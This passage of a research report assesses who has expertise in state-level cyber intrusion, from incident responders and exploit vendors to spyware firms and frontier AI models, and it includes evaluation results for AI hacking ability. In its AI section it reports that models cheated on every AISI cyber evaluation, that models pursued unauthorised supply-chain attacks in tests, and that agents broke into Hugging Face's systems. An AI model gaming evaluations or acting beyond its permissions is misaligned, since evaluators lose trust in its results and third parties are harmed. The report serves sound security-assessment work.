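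Researchers first linked Triangulation to later attacks in 2026. In March, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. Two of the flaws it used were first discovered in Triangulation, but their details had been public for years, so other developers could have written their own exploits for them. Boris Larin, a researcher at Kaspersky, said in The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Kit Reuses 2023 Triangulation Exploit Code in Recent Mass Attacks* (2026) that "shared vulnerabilities alone don't prove shared authorship." Kaspersky therefore compared the code, and its *Coruna* (2026) concluded that one of the kit's five exploits against the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system, was an updated version of the one from Triangulation. The kit's developers had written two of the others after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation, so the exposure had not stopped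 them.

Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both Coruna and Triangulation. That does not identify who used them, because a surveillance company's customer, attackers in Ukraine and financially motivated attackers in China had all used Coruna. Russia's FSB blamed American intelligence for the iPhone spying on the day Kaspersky announced Triangulation, but Kaspersky named no state.

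Much of the knowledge needed for this step belongs to the firm. Google tracks more than 6,000 families of malicious software and added 714 of them in 2025. Mandiant's responders encountered 224 families that year. An analyst who leaves the firm still knows how to compare cases but no longer has access to its archive, and so loses much of the ability to recognise an attacker.

Attackers sometimes watch efforts to remove them and adapt. After one victim of the BRICKSTORM implant began investigating, the attackers installed a new copy and set it to stay silent until a date months ahead. In a case that Volexity took on in September 2025, the same group came back within days of being removed, according to CyberSensus' *A Breach That Kept Restarting*. The attackers used stolen passwords to set up remote access on the victim's firewall. Their return led Volexity to the company that managed the victim's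 IT. There, Volexity found the implant on another firewall, which the group had compromised at least 18 months earlier.

When responders remove attackers from a network, they face an opponent who reacts to them. They learn which footholds the attackers held in reserve and how hard the attackers will work to keep access to a target. A red team rarely has to defend its access this way, and an implant developer at an intelligence agency may never see it happen.

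### The leaked NSA and CIA tools

Investigators normally work out an attacker's methods from what remains on the victim's machines, but two leaks gave them the attackers' own files. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA, including the exploit that later spread WannaCry. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing internal documents about the CIA's tools under the name Vault 7. RAND cites press reports of both leaks as evidence that even organisations that invest heavily in security can suffer severe breaches.

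The files contained working exploits, implants and instructions for their use. Outsiders could see that the NSA had built a shared set of tools that operators could use without having written them, and that the CIA gave its developers written rules for keeping their code from being traced to the United States. The NSA files also included a tool that checked compromised machines for other states' implants. Operators evidently needed to know if another state was already on a machine, if only to avoid being discovered along with it.

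This knowledge is now old. Most of the published NSA files seem to date from 2013 or earlier, and WikiLeaks dated its CIA documents to between 2013 and 2016. The exploits are of little use against up-to-date software. Since then, companies have moved much of their data to cloud services, and security software has become far better at spotting unusual behaviour. The organisation of the work has probably changed more slowly, so the files remain useful for understanding how an agency tests its tools and keeps them secret. Judging what such an agency can do to a well-defended network in 2026 requires more recent evidence. Reading the files also gives no practice in deciding when to use a tool.

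### The intrusions nobody catches

Responders know only about operations that somebody detected, and those are probably not a fair sample. As noted earlier, most of the highly resourced state attacks that many of RAND's national security experts knew of had never become public.

The experts' testimony concerns what the public knows, and responders know more. Mandiant removes details that would identify its clients, and many victims never announce a break-in. A few people at a response firm may therefore know about some of the attacks that RAND's experts had in mind. It is impossible to say how many. Responders would not know about an operation that neither the victim nor any security company noticed.

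Discovery times suffer from the same bias. Mandiant's median includes only intrusions that someone discovered, so it omits an attacker who copied what it wanted in 2025 and left unnoticed. The median's fall from 416 days in 2011 to 14 does not show that states now find it much harder to hide, because the figure covers all attackers, including extortionists who announce themselves. A change in the mix of cases can lower the median even if spies stay hidden as long as ever.

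Triangulation shows how much detection depends on the victim. The attackers had targeted Kaspersky, a security company whose specialists were monitoring the office Wi-Fi. Other victims confirmed their infections after Kaspersky published its findings and the tool for checking backups. If the attackers had left Kaspersky alone, the campaign might have lasted much longer. BRICKSTORM affected many organisations, each of which had a chance to notice it. An OC5 operation against a single AI developer would offer fewer chances for detection.

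Responders can argue that their experience is broader than an operator's. An operator mainly knows the methods of one service, and may know only some of those because of compartmentation. In 2025 alone, Mandiant dealt with espionage groups it linked to China, North Korean workers who had got jobs under false identities, and a group it suspected of being APT44, its name for the GRU's Unit 74455. Responders also see which methods work against private companies that use commercial software, including AI developers.

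This reply is strong when the question is what states usually do. Responders also study operations that largely succeeded before they were detected. The people behind Triangulation and BRICKSTORM, for example, had years or months to collect information before anyone found them. However, responders who see the work of more states still don't see the methods that no state has yet been caught using. Operators also know more about foreign services than the reply suggests, as the NSA's tool for finding other states' implants shows. Some people have both kinds of experience, because response firms hire former agency staff.

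The opinions RAND collected fit this division of knowledge. Its experts mostly agreed about stolen passwords, faulty access controls and other familiar digital attacks, which responders see often. They disagreed much more about physical entry, suppliers and human intelligence, which may leave few traces in a network. They also differed widely on whether attackers have many zero-days, and on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical effects such as a machine's electronic emissions. An experienced responder may have little more evidence on those subjects than the company asking for advice.

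## Exploit sellers, contractors and private researchers

Governments also buy part of their offensive capability from private suppliers, who write exploits, provide spyware or lend staff. Some people at these suppliers are as capable as anyone in a state service, and many used to work in one. Unlike most incident responders, they have hands-on experience of the attacker's side, but usually only of the part their company sells.

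| Supplier | What it provides | Who runs the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit maker | Exploits and sometimes implants, sold or leased to governments | The customer |
| Spyware company | Exploit, implant, servers and control panel as one service | The customer picks the target, and the company's system does most of the technical work |
| Operations contractor | Staff who work beside government employees | The government directs, though contractors may do the hands-on work |
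| Researcher who reports flaws | A description of the flaw, for the software's maker to fix | Nobody |

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris, makes exploits for the United States and some of its allies. Israel's NSO Group is the best-known spyware company. Google's Project Zero finds flaws in widely used software and reports them to the software's makers. People move between these jobs, and many Project Zero researchers came from government teams or companies that sold to governments.

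### From a flaw to a working exploit

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, describes in detail how exploit developers work. Its data came from a group of developers given the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products.

Researchers first look for errors by reading the code or running a fuzzer, a program that feeds software odd input until it crashes. They trace each crash to the faulty code and try to build a proof of concept, a demonstration that causes the crash every time. People who report flaws to software makers often stop there, because the maker only needs to see that the flaw is real.

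Most crashes are useless to an attacker. The developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed estimated the useful share at between under 1 percent and 50 percent. The developer who gave the highest figure used a search method that avoided many worthless flaws. A useful flaw may still provide only part of the access an attacker needs, so developers often combine several in a chain. They then have to make the exploit work on the different product versions that targets may be running.

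Government buyers pay for reliability. Some teams test each version and configuration about a thousand times, and developers often write instructions that warn the operator about side effects, such as entries in the target's logs. But a laboratory can't reproduce every condition of a real network, so an exploit that worked in every test may fail on a busy machine. A good operator will recognise why. The developer usually isn't there to see the failure, since the customer decides whether and how to use the exploit after the sale.

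Exploits also need upkeep. *From Chaos to Capability*, by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, reports on a roundtable of thirty experts that Dartmouth College held in October 2025. One participant, who had developed exploits for more than 25 years, said that a single Apple update often forces everyone who supplies Apple exploits to rework them.

### How long exploits last and who writes them

BUSBY gave RAND information on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, after removing another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive. More than half of the 207 relied on flaws that were still not publicly known in March 2016.

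| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average life of an exploit after its discovery | 6.9 years |
| Shortest-lived quarter | Less than about 1.5 years |
| Longest-lived quarter | More than 9.5 years |
| Time to write an exploit once the flaw was found | 22 days (median); 10 percent took more than 90 days |
| Flaws that others found and made public within a year | About 5.7 percent of the stock |
| Flaws that others found and made public over the full 14 years | 40 percent |

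The 22 days do not include finding the flaw, which developers generally consider the more expensive part of the work. The lifespan estimates are based on the 127 exploits with complete dates, all from a single supplier and limited to those it was willing to show.

The 5.7 percent comes from comparing BUSBY's stock with flaws that had become public, so it does not show the chance that a rival state holds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare the stock with another secret one but could not get the data, and they acknowledged that public flaws were a weak substitute. Two intelligence services looking for ways into the same phone might find the same flaws more often than a service and a public researcher would, and neither would announce it.

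The figures are also old. Software makers now issue fixes faster, and the study predates AI systems that search code for flaws. The study is still good evidence that a skilled private group could keep many zero-days secret for years, which supports RAND's later assumption that leading states hold many of them.

The study also shows that the skill is unevenly spread. RAND charted the careers of 21 BUSBY researchers, and three of them produced 92 of the 204 exploits in the chart. Nine of the others produced only one or two each. Some of the differences may come from luck and timing, since flaws were easier to find in the early years, and the chart also leaves out the withheld exploits. Even so, it suggests that a specialist company can depend on a few people. Researchers with more than one exploit stayed active in the group for about four and a half years on average.

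Experts consulted by Ablon and Bogart estimated that there were between 300 and 3,000 top-tier researchers worldwide, most of them working for government customers. At least ten times as many people searched for flaws in order to report them, but many of those were beginners. More than 26,000 people had signed up with Bugcrowd, a company that pays for reported flaws, and ten of them had earned 23 percent of the payouts.

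### A small and awkward business

An exploit maker may have only three or four customers. Some makers lease an exploit for about two years, usually to one customer at a time, while others sell outright because they can't enforce the terms of a lease. One group estimated that half of the exploits it had developed were never sold. About two dozen companies were selling to the United States and its allies in 2017, and the number was falling.

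Profits from selling exploits were smaller than outsiders often assume. A company with seven or eight top researchers might earn $1 million to $2.5 million a year from exploits, but each researcher could command a salary in the middle to high six figures, so salaries would use up most or all of that income. Many companies therefore also tested clients' networks or sold security products. At one company, the consultants who worked on clients' systems found more zero-days than the research department. So some exploit writers have also attacked whole networks, with the owners' permission.

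Participants at Dartmouth gave similar reasons why venture capitalists stay away. Investors can't predict what researchers will find, one lost government contract can ruin a company, and secrecy makes it hard to show results. Large defence companies therefore often buy the small firms. Kudu Dynamics, for example, sold for $300 million. An assessor looking for a senior exploit developer may find that the person works for a contractor whose government customers get priority on their time.

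### Spyware companies and Google's yearly count

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days that attackers are known to have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 for 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. Google attributed 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. It linked 18 to spyware companies and 15 to state espionage groups, according to Decipher's *Google* (2026), and nine to financially motivated groups. 2025 was the first year in which Google linked more zero-days to spyware companies than to state groups.

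Their lead is narrow. The 18 include both probable and definite cases, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). The lead shrinks to 15 against 12 when only firm attributions are counted, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026). More than half of the 90 zero-days have no known user. Spyware companies also concentrate on phones and browsers, where one attack may need a chain of three or more flaws, and Google counts each flaw separately.

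Google's category for spyware companies includes attacks by their customers, many of which are governments, so the figures don't show that private companies have overtaken states as attackers. Google counts a security service's attacks under the spyware company if the service bought the spyware, and under state groups if it wrote its own. The shift shows that many more governments can now obtain zero-days. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities*, a 2019 paper, cites an earlier finding that FinFisher, a single German spyware product, had 33 likely government users in 32 countries.

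Google can count only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, so its count also misses the best-hidden state operations. Still, spyware companies can evidently break into up-to-date phones, and AI developers' employees carry such phones. A customer could use the spyware to read an engineer's messages. Stealing model weights would take further work inside the AI developer's network, which spyware companies don't normally sell.

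### Contractors inside government operations

DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus describe three ways American companies and individuals support government operations. The first is supplying tools, training and infrastructure. The second is providing access by breaking into a computer, or selling a product that does so, and leaving the government to decide what to do next. In the third, some contractors carry out operations themselves, sitting beside government staff and acting with the agency's legal authority.

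Budget documents support the account of embedded staff. Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force had $52 million in 2025 to buy and improve "expert contract services" for a task force that specialises in getting into devices quickly. A separate budget line for cyber weapons was about $161 million that year. Nightwing, a contractor with 2,200 employees, advertises people, products and processes for offensive operations. Most such firms won't say whether their own employees carry out these operations.

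DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus think it highly likely that government officials set the overall direction even where contractors do the hands-on work. A contractor may therefore have as much practice as a government operator without having chosen a target or decided when to end an operation.

Roundtable participants also said that many operations don't need zero-days, because stolen passwords, human error and weak suppliers often give the same result for far less money. This fits Smeets's low ranking of exploits. However, DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus want the government to give companies a larger role, and some participants work in an industry that would benefit, so their description of how contractors work today is more reliable than their belief that companies could do much more.

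### i-Soon and the cheap end of the market

In February 2024 an unknown person posted several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a hacking contractor based in Shanghai, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, product manuals and staff chats. I-Soon had more than a hundred employees and worked for Chinese police and state security offices. In the chats, employees complained about low pay, and some gambled at mahjong.

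American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers in March 2025. The indictment alleges that customers paid the company between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The company allegedly hacked some targets at a customer's request, and at other times stole data first and then looked for a buyer among dozens of government offices. The accused were at large when the charges became public, so these claims had not been tested at trial.

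The quality of I-Soon's work is hard to judge, because the leak contained mainly documents, not working tools, and sales brochures exaggerate. I-Soon got data from government bodies and telephone companies in several Asian countries, but the files suggest that it asked only about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. A company that earns so little from a ministry's data can't pay a skilled team to spend a year on one well-defended network. Unlike most exploit makers, I-Soon's employees had experience as operators, but probably against much easier targets than a frontier AI developer.

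### Peter Williams and the sale of Trenchant's exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked at the expensive end of the exploit market. He worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s and then joined a small company called Linchpin Labs, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). Linchpin became part of what is now Trenchant, and Williams rose to general manager.

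In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he admitted that between about 2022 and 2025 he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components intended only for the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that openly sells to customers including the Russian government. The department named neither company, but CyberScoop identifies the employer as Trenchant, and Uren identifies the broker as Operation Zero.

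A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, from the security newsletter Zero Day, reports that prosecutors had asked for nine years. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner on the day of the sentencing. The court later set Williams's compensation payment at $10 million, Zero Day reports, although he had admitted causing a $35 million loss.

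His contracts were worth up to $4 million, or about half a million dollars per component. That is many times what i-Soon allegedly charged for an inbox, but an inbox is the result of one break-in, while an exploit may open many devices. The price also doesn't measure the value of his own skill, because he was selling his employer's work.

The contracts included further payments for follow-on support, so the broker evidently expected that it or its customers would need help after delivery, even with a finished product from a leading supplier. Prosecutors said the components had probably been used against many victims, but the department identified none in its announcements. The case therefore doesn't show how well the buyers could use what they bought.

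### Which kinds of expertise suppliers have

Private suppliers are strongest in finding flaws and writing exploits, where the best of them match state teams. Spyware companies and some contractors are also good at implants and infrastructure, since their products have to keep working undetected for many customers. Embedded contractors and employees of companies like i-Soon have experience as operators, unlike exploit developers who have only handed over finished code.

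Judging by the public evidence, suppliers have much less experience of recruiting a target's employees, entering buildings and tampering with deliveries. Their knowledge of planning varies. Some buyers name a target and let the exploit maker work out how to get in, so the maker has to study that organisation as an attacker would. But the maker is normally concerned only with gaining access, and the customer's operation may go on for years after that.

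Few suppliers have run a long operation against one target from beginning to end. Running one means deciding when a valuable exploit is worth risking, whether to recruit one of the target's employees instead, and how to respond if the defenders become suspicious. An exploit maker sees none of these decisions after handing over the exploit. A spyware company may learn from failed infections, but it mostly deals with individual phones. An embedded contractor may see much more, depending on what the government shares.

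Governments that buy tools face the same gap. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* argues that a state can advance rapidly by buying them, but only if it also acquires the people and procedures to use them. Some have also tried to hire the people, as the United Arab Emirates did with former American intelligence staff.

An exploit developer is the right person for an assessor to ask whether a determined team could break a particular firewall or phone, and roughly how long that would take. But the developer may know no more than a good incident responder about what a state would do inside the network in the year after getting in.

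## What AI systems can now do of this work

The best AI models can now find unknown flaws in real software, write exploits for them and take over small practice networks without a person directing each step. Most of the published evidence concerns exploits and movement through networks, with far less on implants, gaining access through people and suppliers, or staying hidden from a capable defender.

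### Finding flaws and writing exploits

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its leading model, describes a test of this skill on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the code of a widely used web browser and an operating system kernel, along with a few common research tools, and told it to break in. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. The experts monitored the test for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends.

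Astra took 29 hours to build a working chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took at most 12 hours to write an exploit for the operating system that gave an ordinary user full control.

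Human developers in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, not counting the search for the flaw. The comparison is rough, because the targets differed and Astra's helpers worked in parallel. Government suppliers also test an exploit on many versions and configurations before they sell it, and OpenAI reports only the one adaptation. Still, a model that gets from source code to a working browser exploit in under two days is doing work few people can do. OpenAI withheld the products' names while their makers fixed the flaws, so outsiders can't yet judge how hard the targets were.

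Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, provided a partly independent check, since it worked with OpenAI on this evaluation. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | GPT-6 Astra solved |
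|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so people's predictions of difficulty are an unreliable guide to which challenges a model can solve. Astra's successes included an exploit that ran code on the server of a widely used database. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit.

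Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of the browser. OpenAI may have given the model more time and more helpers, or the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". Neither has published enough detail to explain the discrepancy.

Scores on known flaws are weaker evidence. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 published flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. But OpenAI warns that some of them may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and came across two zero-days in the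 process.

Another OpenAI test is closer to the problem of protecting an AI developer. It has 22 challenges on the kind of software OpenAI uses internally, including programs that filter outgoing network traffic. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these programs alone, since further barriers surround them.

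### What OpenAI meant by "Critical"

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. The level comes from the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human help.
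- It can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's explanation of the decision closely follows the first condition, and most of the evidence it published is about exploits. A model can therefore be rated Critical for its exploits alone, with no proof that it could run a long operation. Neither condition mentions staying hidden, although the definition of the lower level, High, does. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, one way for a model to qualify as High is to give meaningful help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions into companies or industrial plants. A Critical rating alone doesn't show that a model can do what an OC5 operation does.

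OpenAI may have had mixed motives for the announcement. The designation delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted its use, which is a reason to believe the company. But being known for a dangerously powerful model also attracts attention. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics had already accused a competitor, Anthropic, of exaggerating what its Claude Mythos models could do.

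### Taking over a practice network

Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated network attack built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a small company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's first tests, in April 2026. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and results were still improving at that limit.

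AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the simulation a month later.

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
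| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Not completed; 16 of 32 steps on average | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI had at first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A difference of one success means little with so few attempts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

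AISI acknowledges that these networks are easy targets. The attacker starts with access, no one defends the network, common security tools are missing, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The simulation is also far smaller than an OC5 operation. AISI estimates that it takes 20 hours of work, while a thousand people working on an OC5 operation for a year would put in nearly two million.

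These models are improving quickly, though. AISI also measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. The longest task in the test takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the test can no longer show where the best models begin to fail.

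Later tests have used harder scenarios. Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios that required it to plan and to recover from mistakes. Astra completed nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59 percent of attempts, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. There is reason for caution about all such scores, because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

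AISI has also tested models on a real system, its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using models to attack a copy of the platform that had the same defences but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model combined five steps to reach other users' work, at a cost of under £150, through a weakness that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. An AI developer's researchers work on broadly similar systems, so this result is more relevant to the theft of model weights than the simulations are.

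The platform's basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, but a more advanced one flagged some of the models' behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. A human team might have responded and shut the attacker out, but the exercise did not test that.

### Implants, insiders and suppliers

Public tests show little about how well AI systems can build and operate implants. Astra is very good at working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code, which implant developers need to do when studying an unfamiliar device. In one of OpenAI's tests, it fully solved 99.2 percent of such problems when allowed four attempts, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But none of these tests measured whether a model could build an implant that would work unseen for a year, or whether it could run the servers that control one.

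The tests also leave out recruiting insiders and entering buildings. A model can probably help research an employee or draft a first message, but it can't meet the employee, or protect or threaten them as a state can. The omission is serious because RAND's experts considered human intelligence operations the greatest threat to an AI developer's research ideas.

Models attempt some supply-chain attacks, which compromise software or equipment that the target gets from someone else. Attacks through software can take place entirely on computers. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out such activity in simulations without permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during a test. Altering hardware on its way to the customer still requires people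 with access to the delivery.

### Planning and staying hidden

Irregular also tested three skills separately, using 22 narrow tasks. Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but in only 52 percent of attempts at avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well at avoiding detection, with 51 percent, although it was weaker at the other two skills. With so few tasks, the results may reflect the tasks more than the models, but they are some evidence that models do not necessarily get better at avoiding detection as they get better at breaking in.

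A plausible reason for this is that a model can find out within seconds whether an exploit works and try again, while an operator who makes too much noise may learn only months later, or never, that the defender noticed. The attackers behind BRICKSTORM stayed inside networks for an average of 393 days, which a test lasting hours or even two weeks can't reproduce. AISI said in April that it would build simulations with active monitoring and a response to intruders, but it had not announced a result from one on its blog by late October 2026.

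Testers also do much of the planning that a state service has to do itself. They choose the target, state the objective and decide which systems the model may touch. OpenAI's second condition for Critical comes closest to covering this planning, since it would require a model to devise a new strategy from a general goal.

### Whether AI ends the scarcity

Exploit writing was perhaps the scarcest technical skill in the field. Ablon and Bogart's study estimated that there were at most a few thousand top-tier researchers worldwide. Models can now do much of this work for anyone with access to them, and the price is falling. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, if both charge the same per token. An assessor who could never have hired a leading exploit writer can therefore have a model search a developer's systems for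 flaws.

The ability is also spreading. The security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out that GPT-5.5, which AISI found comparable to Mythos Preview, was publicly available. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. A state can also benefit from a model that does only part of the work. Its own officers can recruit an insider and plan the operation while many copies of the model look for flaws. This might allow an OC4 operation to use exploits that only an OC5 operation once had the resources for.

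The opposing argument is that somebody still has to judge what a model produces. When AISI's staff asked models to review the platform's source code, the models labelled many findings high or critical that were minor or impossible to exploit. Only the most experienced engineers could sort them, so a method that seemed easy took the most human time. OpenAI's experts likewise had to notice that the first browser they supplied lacked some of its protections. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, mentions an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well, but only with more preparation by its user.

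Good engineers can do the work in these examples without a background in state hacking. AISI's sorting depended on knowing AISI's own code. Experience of state operations matters more when a model finds nothing. Suppose an assessor runs a model against a developer's network for a month and it fails to reach the weights. The assessor can read a record of everything the model tried, but needs to know what a state would have done instead. A state might have gone through the company that manages the firewalls, or waited a year for an administrator to make a mistake. A model trained mostly on public material is unlikely to know methods that states have kept secret. It might reinvent one, since models do find unpublished flaws, but an assessor without inside experience could not tell how many of a state's methods the model had tried.

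On present evidence, AI is ending the scarcity of the skills needed to write exploits and do routine work inside poorly defended networks. It has done much less to replace people who can judge whether a failed attack means that a developer is safe. That could change if models begin to succeed against defenders who are looking for them.

### Developers as holders of offensive capability

A company that trains such a model itself holds part of a top-tier state attacker's capability. During testing, OpenAI's staff had working exploits for a major browser and operating system before their makers knew of the flaws. OpenAI then reported the flaws to them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would restrict the model's strongest functions. OpenAI planned to give these functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders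 through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The model is supposed to refuse forbidden requests from everyone else. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Further safeguards check what Astra does. OpenAI must also control its models when no outsider is misusing them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although Astra was not involved.

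Someone who stole Astra's weights could run it without OpenAI's monitoring and could try to train away its refusals. The thief could then use as many copies to write exploits as the available computers could run. OpenAI has encrypted the stored versions of Astra and tightened access to them. As these models get better at writing exploits, states have more to gain by stealing one, and developers have more need of an assessor who can judge whether a theft would succeed.

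## How many people hold the expertise

Nobody has published a count of the people with hands-on experience in top-tier state hacking. The services that employ them keep the number secret, and their former staff work for many companies that have no reason to report how many they employ. People who want a figure usually use one produced for another purpose.

| Figure | What it measures | Basis | Purpose |
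|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 people (2010) | Americans with specialised security skills | One expert's judgement | To argue for more training |
| About 1,000 people (2010) | Staff of an imagined force for attacking the United States | One expert's plan | A conference talk |
| 300 to 3,000 people (2017) | The world's top-tier zero-day researchers | Opinions of experts in the business | A study of how long zero-days stay secret |
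| At least 10,000 hours (2023) | Labour for one state-grade attack | Rough calculation | To judge how AI systems might carry out such attacks |
| 1,000 people (2024) | Staff of one OC5 operation | Threshold set with experts' advice | To classify attacks |
| More than 175,000 people (2024) | China's hackers | Inference from a ratio | To show the scale of state hacking |
| 164,000 to 3,492,000 people (2024) | American cybersecurity workers | Employment statistics | To help match workers with jobs |
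| 14,542 people (end of 2024) | All military and civilian staff of units aligned with US Cyber Command | Official count | An audit for Congress |

The estimate of 300 to 3,000 comes closest to a count of top-tier experts, but it covers only people who find flaws and write exploits. It leaves out operators, implant builders and everyone who gets access through employees, buildings or suppliers.

### Gosler's 1,000 and the shortage at the top

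The oldest figure comes from Jim Gosler, a fellow at Sandia National Laboratories who was also a visiting scientist at the NSA. He thought the United States had about 1,000 people with the necessary skills and needed 10,000 to 30,000. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, cited his figure in a 2010 report on the shortage of security specialists. Gosler was well placed to judge, but the figure was an expert's impression, and no published survey supports it.

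Accounts differ on which skills he meant. SC Magazine's *United States lacking adequate cyber workforce* describes them as the specialised skills "to defend cyberspace". CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap*, published nine years later, connects the number with people who can design secure systems, write safe code and build tools to stop and detect attacks. Ballenstedt's *30,000 Cyber Pros* mentions only essential specialised skills. It also says the government needed the 10,000 to 30,000 people, whereas SC Magazine says the country needed them.

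None of the three accounts mentions breaking into foreign networks. Gosler may have been thinking partly of attackers, given his post at the NSA, and attack and defense require many of the same technical skills. But these accounts don't support citing his figure of 1,000 as the number of American state hackers.

The figure is also 16 years old, and training has changed since. In 2012 the NSA began recognising university programmes in cyber operations, because it had found that graduates of the security programmes it already endorsed lacked technical depth and practice. Students in the newer programmes must write exploits for vulnerable systems. About 20 programmes had qualified by the time of the later CSIS paper. Their graduates start work with a much better grasp of how attacks work, but they still have to learn how to operate against a defender who might notice them.

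In the RAND study *Hackers Wanted*, Libicki, Senty and Pollak (2014) examined whether such shortages last. Drawing on earlier research, interviews with managers and educators, and labour economics, they found that even organisations able to train most of their own specialists had trouble recruiting and keeping the upper tier. But they expected higher pay and more education to correct the general shortage. They warned that drastic measures would take five to ten years to show results and might produce too many people with narrow skills.

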